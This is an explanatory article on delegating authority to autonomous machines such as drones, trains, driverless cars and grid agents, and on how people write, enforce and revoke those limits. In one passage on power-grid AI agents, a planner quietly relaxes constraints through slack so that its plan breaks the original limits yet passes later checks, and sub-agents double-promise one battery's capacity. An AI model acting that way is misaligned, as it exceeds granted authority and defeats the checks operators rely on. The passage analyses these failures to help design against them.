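# Delegated authority in autonomous physical systems: how people set, enforce and revoke its limits

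## What does it mean to give a machine authority?

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and controls physical equipment. Examples include a car that steers itself along a motorway, a driverless train, an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, and the relays that disconnect a failing line from a power grid. For a long time, most such software carried out what a person had just ordered. Increasingly, it also chooses the action, often because a person would be too slow or too far away to choose.

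Anyone who deploys an autonomous machine has to decide what it may do without being told to, what limits apply and how to stop it. People face the same questions when they delegate to one another, but physical equipment makes them harder to answer well. Nobody can undo a collision, and an aircraft cannot pause in mid-air while its owner reconsiders. An employer can also rely on a new employee's common sense to fill gaps in the instructions, whereas someone has to specify a machine's authority beforehand in a form that software can apply.

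### Five things that come apart

Capability, autonomy, authority, control and responsibility vary separately, so a more advanced machine does not necessarily have more of each. Capability is what a machine can do. Autonomy is its ability to choose and carry out actions without a person's input at each step. Authority is what people permit it to decide and do. Control is the cycle of perceiving, choosing and acting that moves a situation to where the controller wants it. Responsibility is the duty to see that things go right and exposure to blame, and sometimes to legal liability, when they go wrong.

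Around 2010, a European research project called HAVEit built cars with three modes, from light assistance to high automation. In normal driving, the automation was capable of handling any share of the work, including all of it, but it had no authority to change modes. It could only suggest a change, and the driver decided.

A machine can be autonomous with very little capability. The Harpy, a loitering munition, does little more than circle over an area until it detects a radar that meets preset criteria and then dive into it, but it does this with no human to consult. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen points out that weapons of this kind work well without artificial intelligence.

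When an airliner's co-pilot is flying and the captain is assisting, the co-pilot has control, but the captain keeps the authority to take it back at any moment. Responsibility can also become separated from control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do.

Official definitions often blur autonomy and authority. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, defined autonomy as a capability that lets an action be automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing (quoted in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). By 2016 the board described autonomy as resulting from "the delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", a phrase that the company Cougaar Software repeats on its website. The earlier definition treats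 autonomy as a property of the machine, while the later one makes it depend on somebody's permission. A drone would then lose its autonomy when its owner withdrew permission, even though its code had not changed. Separate terms are better because engineers have to redesign a machine to change its autonomy, whereas a supervisor can change its authority with an order.

Human-factors researchers have proposed a rule for keeping these quantities in proportion. For each actor, person or machine, let *R* be the set of tasks for which the actor is responsible, *A* the tasks over which it has authority and *C* the tasks it is capable of performing. A consistent design satisfies

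*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *C*.

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to influence, and they should have authority to do only what they are able to do. Ability here includes having the time and tools as well as the skill. Designers sometimes break these rules knowingly. In an emergency, the HAVEit car could take over from a driver who was too slow to react, but the driver kept the authority to override it because the law at the time required that.

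### The parts of a delegation

Suppose a drone that inspects a chemical plant is allowed to fly and take photographs inside the fence, but not to leave or to open valves. Its battery could carry it well past the fence, and the radio link it uses to upload pictures also reaches the plant's motorised valves, so it is able to do both of the things it is forbidden to do. Its authority is then much narrower than its capability, and something other than inability has to keep it within its limits.

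A grant is one specific delegation of authority. For the drone it might look like this.

| Part of the grant | The inspection drone |
|---|---|
| Who grants | The shift manager, who has charge of flights on the site |
| Who receives | This drone, running the software version that the plant has approved |
| What it may do | Fly, hover, take photographs |
| Limits | Stay inside the fence; send no valve commands; finish by the end of the shift |
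| Duty to report | Position and battery throughout; a suspected leak at once; any reason it cannot continue |
| Revocation | The shift manager or the operator can recall it at any time |

The shift manager can delegate only authority she has, so if only the control room may open valves, she cannot authorise a drone to open them. Naming the software version matters because an update can change the machine's behaviour without changing its appearance or serial number. The limits on the drone's authority are also distinct from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its engineers designed it to work. A drone designed for winds of up to 12 metres per second may have permission to fly only in winds of up to 6 metres per second.

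Revoking a machine's authority depends on the machine reporting its condition. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) asked for machines whose users can easily tell whether the machine is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and can act if it is not. An operator who learns of trouble only after the battery has died cannot recall the machine, even with the authority to do so.

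People must also decide who can change the grant itself. Permission to perform a task does not include permission to take on more of it. In HAVEit, the car could raise its own share of control only for emergency braking or when the driver ignored escalating alarms. The natural setting for the inspection drone is to let it request a longer flight but never approve one.

### Ten levels and four stages

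The best-known scale of delegation came from work at sea. In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, remotely operated arms were clumsy in murky water, and no robot could do the job alone. Engineers therefore proposed letting a computer handle short stretches of work while a person planned, watched and stepped in. One arm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could learn to take a nut off a bolt by gripping it, turning it half a revolution and pulling outward. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the arm went back and turned the nut again. This small delegation had a defined task, a force limit and a way to revoke it, since the operator could take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

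*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of dividing work between a person and a computer. The table follows the later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
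| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person if it judges that it should |
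| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

The steps between levels differ in kind. A human's silence blocks an action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. If a drone proposes flying close to a hot pipe and the radio link drops, it stays away at level 5 and goes in at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power to act and differ only in its duty to report. The scale doesn't include limits on what the machine can reach, so a drone at level 6 with access to the valves should cause more concern than one at level 10 inside a locked hangar.

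Most of the ten steps concern choosing and carrying out an action. Parasuraman and colleagues took a broader view and split a system's work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the drone, the stages correspond to pointing the camera, recognising a possible leak, choosing to take a closer look, and flying there.

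Once the stages are separate, the trouble with giving a whole system one number becomes plain. Suppose someone scores one drone at 9, 9, 1 and 9 on the four stages and another at 7 throughout. Both average 7. The first drone never chooses anything, because a person makes every decision, whereas the second makes its own decisions and tells the operator afterwards. (Averaging ranks is dubious arithmetic anyway, but a single label such as "semi-autonomous" does the same thing less visibly.)

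The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) took this objection much further. Its task force reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" and called them counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly implied that a vehicle works at one level for an entire mission. The task force wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly to person or machine, and to let the allocation vary by mission phase. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, later collected further complaints. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of them, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's case in their reply, and added that models built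 on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the scales, arguing that a simplified and elaborated version, built around an overall "degree of automation", answers some of Kaber's concerns about usefulness in design. More automation tends to help while things go well but leave the operator worse placed when it fails. Testing that trade-off or comparing two designs requires some ordering from less to more automation. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, offers a workable compromise, a grid in which designers choose a level for each function and the level for a given task can shift over time. A scale used this way, one function at a time, withstands the Defense Science Board's objection, but it cannot replace the grant of authority because it doesn't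 specify the limits of that authority.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy writing often uses coarser terms, based on a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine needs approval for each action, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person can intervene, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. Level 5 puts the operator in the loop and level 6 on it. From level 7 upward, the operator is on the loop if they still have a working way to stop the machine, and otherwise out of it.

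Like the levels, these positions apply to a particular function at a given moment. The drone's operator might be on the loop during a routine circuit, in the loop for any approach to a hot pipe, and out of the loop for the ninety seconds when a steel tower blocks the radio. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of what is happening. This can be true of an operator even while the procedures place them on the loop.

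Involving a person more closely in a weapon's operation does not always give people more control over it. Schraagen cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who argued that an operator approving strikes under time pressure, with too much information to take in, is more likely to make a mistake than the many people who plan a guided missile's target in advance. By that argument, a Tomahawk missile that nobody steers in flight may be under better human control than a weapon fired by a tired operator.

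### Bounded autonomy and the naval gun

Schraagen argues that all machine autonomy is bounded. He adapts the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people reason within a simplified model of their situation because the full problem is too complex for them. Schraagen says machines likewise act autonomously only within a simplified model of the world.

Schraagen arrives at this position by criticizing existing definitions. Kaber's strict definition requires an autonomous agent to be viable in its surroundings, independent of help and self-governing, meaning free to set its own goals. A machine that lacks any of these is merely automated, so hardly any machine in service would qualify as autonomous. In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. That includes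 weapons whose targets people have already described in software, so the label is little help in working out who is in charge. Schraagen relaxes Kaber's conditions. A boundedly autonomous machine is viable for some functions and for some time, acts without help within parameters that people set earlier, and pursues goals that people gave it.

He then separates platform autonomy, what the machine does by itself once it is active, from mission autonomy, what it should do and within which constraints. The name "mission autonomy" is confusing because he assigns it to people, but it is close to what a grant of authority contains. The idea is older. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a Federation of American Scientists notice about the 2012 Defense Science Board study, had already explained autonomy as automating a particular function within programmed limits.

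Close-in naval guns are a good test of these definitions because they seem to have so few limits. Engineers developed the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper in the 1970s, without artificial intelligence, to protect warships from incoming threats. Once a sailor activates the gun, it searches, tracks and fires by itself at anything that matches a profile, such as an angle of approach and a speed within limits that operators set. The crew supervises it in real time and can physically disable it. The gun is autonomous under the directive but not under Kaber's definition, because it sets no goals of its own. Schraagen's account fits the gun better than either, because one can identify the people who chose each limit. He adds that software able to tell friend from foe would make the gun more intelligent but not much more autonomous.

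But the gun will also destroy a friendly target that matches the profile. When that happens, the machine stays within the authority it was granted but does something nobody wanted. The philosopher Linda Eggert makes the related argument that programming a weapon at one time does not put it under human control later, when it picks an individual target. Schraagen replies that proper testing would have exposed any gap between the constraints and the behaviour, and that commanders would refuse a weapon with such a gap. This is a fair answer for the gun, because its profile consists of a few physical quantities and not much over open water fits them. It is weaker as a general answer because, as Schraagen himself warns, test conditions often fail to represent conditions of use.

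The thesis is also rather easy to satisfy, because people build and activate every one of these machines, so each will always have some bound of human origin. It is useful because it directs attention to who chose the bounds and how well they match what those people wanted. For example, the inspection drone could stay inside its fence and leave every valve alone, but still hover in the path of a crane.

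## How are the limits of a machine's authority written down?

To keep the inspection drone out of the crane's path, the shift manager has to write a limit that refers to the crane and uses quantities the drone's software can compare with something it measures or receives. "Keep clear of the crane" contains no such quantity, so she could instead write "Stay at least 10 metres outside the circle that the jib can reach". The software can check this as long as someone enters the crane's location that day.

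### Seven kinds of limit

Limits on physical machines mostly fall into seven kinds, which differ in how much a program needs to know to check them. Limits on place restrict where the machine may be, limits on time restrict when it may act, and limits on permitted actions list what it may do. To check these three, a program needs only the machine's position, a clock and the next command. Limits on the size and rate of a command restrict how hard the machine may accelerate, push or steer and how abruptly the command may change, so the program must also remember the previous command.

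Limits on physical state cover the condition of the machine, such as its battery charge, and of whatever it controls, such as the pressure in a tank. A cumulative budget caps a total over many actions, which requires a record of every action since counting began. Other limits depend on outside conditions, such as wind or people nearby, that the machine may be unable to observe.

The drone's full grant might read as follows. (The figures are invented.)

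| Line of the grant | Content |
|---|---|
| From and to | From the shift manager on duty to drone 3, running approved software version 4.2 |
| Task | Photograph the 40 inspection points; take a closer look at any suspected leak |
| Place | At least 10 m inside the fence; 5 to 40 m above the ground; at least 10 m outside the crane's reach |
| Time | 14:00 to 22:00 today |
| Permitted actions | Fly, hover, take photographs, upload them; nothing else |
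| Size and rate of commands | Speed up to 5 m/s; acceleration and braking up to 2 m/s² |
| Physical state | Battery above 30%; motors below 80°C |
| Cumulative budget | 12 flights; 5 minutes in total within 3 m of a hot pipe |
| Outside conditions | Wind up to 6 m/s; no gas alarm; nobody under the flight path |
| Sub-grants | None |
| Duty to report | Position and battery throughout; a suspected leak at once; any reason it cannot continue |
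| Revocation and change | The shift manager or the operator can recall the drone; only the shift manager can extend the grant |

The lines of the grant depend on one another. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. For the drone that is 6.25 metres, and the rest of the 10-metre margin at the fence allows for reaction time and errors in the position fix. If the shift manager later raises the speed limit to 8 metres per second without changing the line about the fence, the stopping distance grows to 16 metres, and the drone could cross the fence while braking as hard as its grant permits.

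The words "nothing else" make the grant a closed list, so the drone may not use a new ability until somebody adds it. If the grant had instead permitted everything except valve commands, a software update that let the drone switch on a loudspeaker or open a gate would have widened its authority without anyone deciding to.

The drone's software can apply the limits in the table only if they are also written as a machine-readable policy, a set of rules that software evaluates before an action goes ahead. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) applies this idea to a program that manages a city's water network. Its policy would set minimum and maximum reservoir levels and a maximum pressure. The program would act freely within those bounds and refer high-consequence decisions outside them to a person.

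A person could instead approve each action, but approvals given by reflex limit very little. In South's example, an advertising program turns one instruction into hundreds of budget changes within seconds, and the person facing all those requests starts approving them without thinking. The water network, however, is only an untested scenario, and writing a pressure limit as a rule is much easier than choosing the right pressure.

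### The operational design domain

Road-vehicle engineers have a well-developed vocabulary for outside conditions. The engineering society SAE International, whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, describes a driving system's operational design domain by geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic. Only Level 5 has no such restriction. A Level 4 car can drive itself without a person ready to take over, but only inside its domain.

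The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing a domain. Its three main branches are scenery (such as road types, junctions and structures), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (the surrounding traffic and the vehicle itself). For each branch, an engineer states which values the system can handle. The domain of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams might include divided motorways without roadworks, daylight, rain up to a stated number of millimetres per hour, and speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour.

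A list of separate ranges can miss combinations of conditions that cause failure. A system might handle rain and darkness separately but fail when headlights reflect off a wet road at night. The specification then needs a conditional rule, such as allowing the system to operate after dark only on dry roads. With many attributes, there are far more combinations than anyone can test, so every domain depends partly on engineers' judgement about which ones matter.

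J3016 and ISO 34503 give manufacturers common terms for describing a domain but let them choose the values. The machine's designers set its domain, and they may know nothing about the place where it will work. Whoever grants authority should permit only conditions within that domain, as the shift manager did with the drone's wind limit.

### The movement authority

Railways define a train's authority unusually precisely. Under the European Train Control System, a signalling standard that lets trains cross borders without changing equipment, a train may move only within a movement authority. In the radio-based version, a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends the train this authority, which mainly specifies a point on the track, the end of authority, that the train may not pass. Many of these trains still have a driver, and the authority binds both the driver and the on-board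 computer.

The on-board computer turns this limit on place into a limit on speed. In simplified form, a train that can brake at rate *b* and is at distance *d* from the end of its authority may travel no faster than

*v* = √(2*bd*).

A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared may travel at about 135 kilometres per hour when it is 1,000 metres from the end of its authority, and at about 67 kilometres per hour when it is 250 metres away. The real calculation also allows for gradients, the delay before the brakes take effect and uncertainty about the train's position. The radio block centre normally extends the authority as the train approaches, so the end keeps moving ahead of the train.

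A train's movement authority can also lapse. The radio block centre may divide the authority into sections and attach a timer to each. If the train has not passed a set point in a section before the timer runs out, the end of authority moves back to the start of that section. For example, a train that stands too long at a platform loses its authority to enter the junction beyond.

This form works well on railways for two reasons. A train moves along a line, so one distance describes most of what matters about its position. A single system, the interlocking, also allocates the track. It sets the points, locks a route for one train and refuses any conflicting route until the first is clear. A drone has neither advantage, since it can approach the fence from any direction and share the air above the plant with a crane directed by a different foreman. Even on the railway, a movement authority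 accounts only for what trackside equipment detects, so a tree that has fallen across the line does not shorten it.

### Delegating in as much detail as the operator wants

An operator can't describe a mission for a team of aircraft as a point on a single scale, and may have only a minute to give the order. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* starts from how supervisors handle the same problem with people. A supervisor can give a trusted subordinate a goal and a less trusted one a list of steps, and can vary the detail from one task to the next. Each delegation defines a window of authority within which the subordinate may decide. To delegate to a machine this way, the operator needs to share a language for tasks with it. Miller lists five things an operator should be able to express in that language, each of which creates a different duty.

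| The operator gives | The machine must | For the inspection drone |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Find the source of the gas smell |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | Fly this route in this order |
| A prohibition | Avoid the action or state, or report that it cannot | Do not fly over the loading bay |
| A stipulation | Include the action or state, or report that it cannot | Pass pump 7 on the way |
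| A policy | Get as much value as possible under stated priorities | Leaks matter more than rust |

A machine given only a goal has the most freedom, because it can choose the means. Prohibitions reduce that freedom somewhat. A plan removes most of it and makes the operator responsible for whether the steps work.

Miller and his colleagues built this into an interface called Playbook, named after the book of set moves that a sports team learns. In one prototype, an operator planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft by choosing one of three plays. For the play "airfield denial", the operator had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and let the planning software fill in the rest, or open the play and specify more, such as particular aircraft, waypoints, or whether to fly in formation. A workable plan for several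 aircraft could take as few as five selections. The software reported when the operator's stipulations were impossible to meet, for instance because the target lay beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

The drone may do only what its grant allows, whereas the Playbook planner may decide anything the operator leaves out. This freedom is tolerable because the planner can choose only from a library of tasks that people wrote beforehand. A significant gap in the prototypes was that they supported plans and stipulations but not yet prohibitions, so an operator could order an attack on an airfield but could not put a particular valley off limits. Miller thought adding prohibitions would take only modest changes to the interface and planner.

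A separate system used policies to share out radio bandwidth on a battlefield. A commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, and a particular reconnaissance unit's requests for the same information 0.8. The most specific matching statement applied. Superiors could then replace the value or blend it with their own. In Miller's illustration, a request that starts at 0.9 drops to 0.5 when the next commander's figure replaces it, then rises to 0.6 when the system averages that with the top commander's 0.7. Such a policy sets a machine's priorities without forbidding anything. A request rated 0.1 still goes through when the network is quiet, so ruling something out requires a prohibition as well.

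Miller's group had not yet run rigorous user trials when he wrote. The main early evidence came from *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. In the first of three experiments, a simple Playbook interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opposing team switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual steering by waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and whether it could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but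 not with eight.

This supports letting operators choose the level of detail, at least when they have attention to spare. It is weaker evidence about limits, because the experimenters measured whether people won a simulated game, and a team can win while its robots do things the operator would have forbidden if asked.

### Task and movement space in European law

A Playbook operator sets limits for one mission, but manufacturers also have to set limits that last as long as the machine does. European law will soon require them to do so for machines that learn. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers machines that work more or less autonomously and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", meaning that it can change as the machine learns. Their control systems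 must not cause them to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This requires two of the seven kinds of limit, those on permitted actions and on place. Heute's *Mähroboter*, a consumer article from Austria, gives the example of a robot mower that learns as it works but must still never leave its work area to mow the pavement.

The regulation leaves the manufacturer to define the task and the space. As part of the risk assessment, the manufacturer determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. For autonomous mobile machinery, the instructions for use must describe the intended travel, working areas and danger zones, so at least part of the limit is written in the manual. Control systems must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

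The European Union also limits the remote supervisor's authority. Where autonomous mobile machinery needs a "supervisory function", a remote link that someone watches from time to time, the supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor cannot use it to assign new work or steer the machine through a job. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is inactive, and it must carry out its own safety functions even while following the supervisor's orders.

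The supervisory function may permit remote actions, including starts and stops, only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for a remote start, but read literally, it also blocks a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. The likeliest solution is to treat the loss of the picture as a loss of the supervisory function, so that the machine stops by itself, but the wording leaves designers to work this out.

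These rules apply from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. After that date, dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before it. In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation to oblige the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording on task and movement space or the January 2027 date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational-risk body, notes that the amendment's practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

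Most of this may not apply to the inspection drone, because the regulation excludes aeronautical products to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same safety requirements. A wheeled robot doing the same round of the plant would not have this exemption.

### How written limits fail

Some grants limit each action but not the total. Suppose the drone may correct its altitude by at most half a metre at a time, and its altimeter sticks at a reading that is too high. The drone descends half a metre, but the reading doesn't change, so it descends again. After thirty corrections it is 15 metres lower, though each correction was within the limit. Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, had the same weakness, because each nose-down adjustment was limited in size but could be repeated. If *n* actions may each change something by up to *δ*, the total change can reach *nδ*, so without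 a cap on *n* the total is unlimited. A cumulative budget supplies the cap, provided that restarting the software does not reset the count.

Limits are also hard to enforce when they depend on conditions the machine cannot sense. The drone's grant sets a wind limit of 6 metres per second, but the only anemometer may stand at the gatehouse while the wind gusts around a tower 300 metres away. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second, the software has to stop flights at a reading of 4.5 to keep the true wind below 6. A margin like this works when the size of the error is known, but even the most cautious software can't confirm that there is "nobody under the flight path" when a roof hides the walkway from the camera.

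The person writing the grant then has to change the surroundings or the sensors. The European Union gives makers of autonomous mobile machinery the same choice for preventing collisions. They can confine the machine to a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, fit devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. At the chemical plant, locking the gate to the walkway during flights would replace a condition the drone cannot check with one a gate switch can signal.

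Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, examine what could happen if AI agents took over work that licensed dispatchers now do on power grids. Dispatchers use optimisation software to find a cheap pattern of generation that keeps every line within its rating. When no pattern satisfies all the constraints, the dispatcher has to decide which to relax and whose permission that needs. An agent given only a goal would have to decide this too. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing permissions cannot contain such an agent, because grid operators authorise particular actions, such as a switching order, whereas the agent receives a goal and chooses its own actions.

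Let *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 express a limit on a plan *x*, for example that a line's load minus its rating must not exceed zero. Planners often replace this with *g*(*x*) ≤ *s*, where *s* is a slack of zero or more, and add a penalty for slack to the quantity they minimise. When the original problem has no solution, the planner returns a plan with *s* greater than zero. That plan breaks the original limit, but a later check against the revised problem finds nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this as exercising an authority that nobody granted. The inspection drone could do it by cutting the fence margin from 10 metres to 4 because no route at 10 metres reaches all 40 points before the battery runs down.

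One proposal is to write the grant of authority at the level of the goal, in four parts: the family of problems the agent may pose, the constraints it may relax, limits on the whole trajectory, and a quota of commitments it may make to others. A separate layer can veto a problem before anyone solves it. An agent with moderate autonomy may propose relaxing a constraint from the approved set but may not carry out the change. The trajectory needs its own limits because a plan can begin and end within limits but break them on the way. For example, a power grid may be able to withstand the loss of any one component before and after a series of switching operations, but not during them.

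The fourth part of the grant covers promises. Grid operators pay for reserve, which is capacity held ready in case a power station fails. Suppose a coordinating agent has authority over a 10-megawatt battery and gives sub-grants to two other agents, each of which may offer the battery's capacity as reserve. If both sell 10 megawatts, each stays within its sub-grant, but the operator records 20 megawatts of reserve and the battery can deliver only 10. Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger in which every commitment corresponds to one physical quantity that no other commitment can use, much as railway interlocking prevents two trains from being given the same section of track.

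All of this is a proposal. Zhang and colleagues present eight such failures as testable predictions but test none of them. They say the few prototype agents for energy systems work only on simulators. The double promise, however, is a matter of arithmetic and can happen without AI. It also exposes a gap in a popular rule that each sub-grant should be narrower than the grant it came from. South recommends narrowing authority at every step and describes digital credentials whose holder can issue a more restricted version without contacting a central server. Both sub-grants over the battery could follow this rule, since neither exceeds 10 megawatts, but their sum could still exceed the battery's limit.

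A ledger limits the total promised but brings back the central record that such credentials were meant to avoid, and nobody can make a new promise while that record is unreachable. The coordinating agent could instead split the battery beforehand, giving 6 megawatts to one sub-grant and 4 to the other. This needs no shared record, but some of the battery sits idle whenever one holder has no buyer for its share.

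## How much authority should a machine be given, and when should that change?

Most limits have a drawback, as splitting the battery does. If the shift manager fixes the inspection drone's speed in advance, the drone can't adjust it to the light and wind its sensors detect on the day. If she lets the software choose any speed, nothing prevents its mistakes from damaging the pipework. How much freedom she should allow depends on how much information the drone has that she lacks, and on how far its choices differ from the ones she would make with the same information.

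### A theory of delegation

The economist Bengt Holmström set out this trade-off in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, a principal relies on an agent that knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She cannot pay the agent for choosing well, so she can only limit which actions it may take. The agent then takes the permitted action it likes best.

Suppose the right speed for photographing a pipe lies between 0 and 1 metre per second, with every value equally likely. The drone can work out the right speed and the shift manager cannot. However, the drone's software always aims 0.2 metres per second too fast, because its engineers tuned it to save battery. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

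| What the shift manager permits | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One fixed speed, 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Any speed | 0.040 |
| Any speed up to 0.8 | 0.029 |

With a fixed speed of 0.5, the loss is the average squared distance between 0.5 and the right speed, which is 1/12. With free choice, the drone always flies 0.2 too fast, so the loss is 0.04. Under the cap, the drone still flies 0.2 too fast whenever the right speed is below 0.6, which happens 60% of the time and adds 0.024 to the loss. When the right speed is above 0.6, the drone flies at 0.8, which is anywhere from 0.2 too fast to 0.2 too slow. Those cases add only about 0.005.

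The best cap is 0.8 because 0.8 is the average of the right speeds between 0.6 and 1. The shift manager would choose it herself if all she knew was that the drone wanted to go at least that fast. For a bias of *b* (up to 0.5), the best cap is 1 − *b*, and the average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. At a bias of 0.5 the drone always flies at the cap, so the shift manager might as well fix the speed.

Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out the general solution in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). They showed that an unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise the best set may have gaps, which force the agent to choose between options that are far apart.

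In some ways this model suits machines better than employees, because a drone can't be paid a bonus and a limit in software is harder to negotiate than one a manager enforces. But the model also assumes a known, constant bias, which real machines rarely have. If an update makes the drone aim 0.2 too slow, it never reaches the cap of 0.8, so the cap gives no protection and the loss goes back to 0.040. If the update removes the bias altogether, the cap becomes the only source of error and the loss is about 0.003.

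Other assumptions in Holmström's model fail too. The model assumes that the agent knows the right action, but a drone with a fogged lens does not. It also assumes that the agent chooses the best action its limits allow, but a controller trained without a speed cap may, once capped, plan a route as though the drone could still fly faster, and run short of battery. Squared error is a poor measure of physical harm, since a small excess of speed may do nothing until the drone can no longer stop before a wall. The model therefore supports giving more freedom to a machine that has better information and errs less, but somebody has to measure the machine's errors to set an actual limit.

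### Widening authority in stages

People must give a machine some authority before they can measure its errors, so they usually start with a little and extend it as evidence accumulates. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) legally requires this for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then with no driver, before they can apply to offer the vehicles commercially. Since April 2026, each testing stage has required 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A heavy truck therefore needs a million test miles, of which 200,000 must be in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

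As well as miles driven, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to test throughout the intended operational design domain and report collisions and hard braking from the previous 12 months. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, covering matters such as functional safety, cybersecurity and the behaviour of its AI. The DMV must then be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this phrase, so the last step depends on officials' judgement.

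The resulting permit resembles the drone's grant. It covers particular vehicle models, roads, areas, hours and conditions. The manufacturer needs new approval to add to any of these, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or to change the level of automation. Before applying for any of these changes, a light-vehicle manufacturer must normally test for another 25,000 miles, and a heavy-truck manufacturer for another 250,000.

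The DMV can also narrow a permit by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a safety driver again, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer regains the lost authority by submitting data that show how it dealt with the problem. However, the permit does not expire, so a manufacturer that attracts no complaint never has to make its full case again.

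Companies can divide the legal stages further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, opens its driverless service in a new city to employees before the public. When it began using a new car model in 2026, it put a specialist back on board, even though the same generation of its driving system was already carrying passengers without one.

### How much evidence is enough?

A clean record tells the person granting authority less than one might expect. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

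(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

An inspection drone that completes 300 flights without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 100, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

If a light vehicle completes California's 50,000-mile minimum for one stage without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate is still 60 per million miles. That is 16 times the rate of 3.77 per million that Waymo estimates for human drivers in its service areas. Completing both stages without an injury crash lowers the bound to eight times the human rate, but even that figure is generous to the car, because safety drivers may have prevented crashes during the first stage. The mileage minimum can reveal a badly faulty vehicle, but most of the argument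 for giving the car more authority has to come from the safety case.

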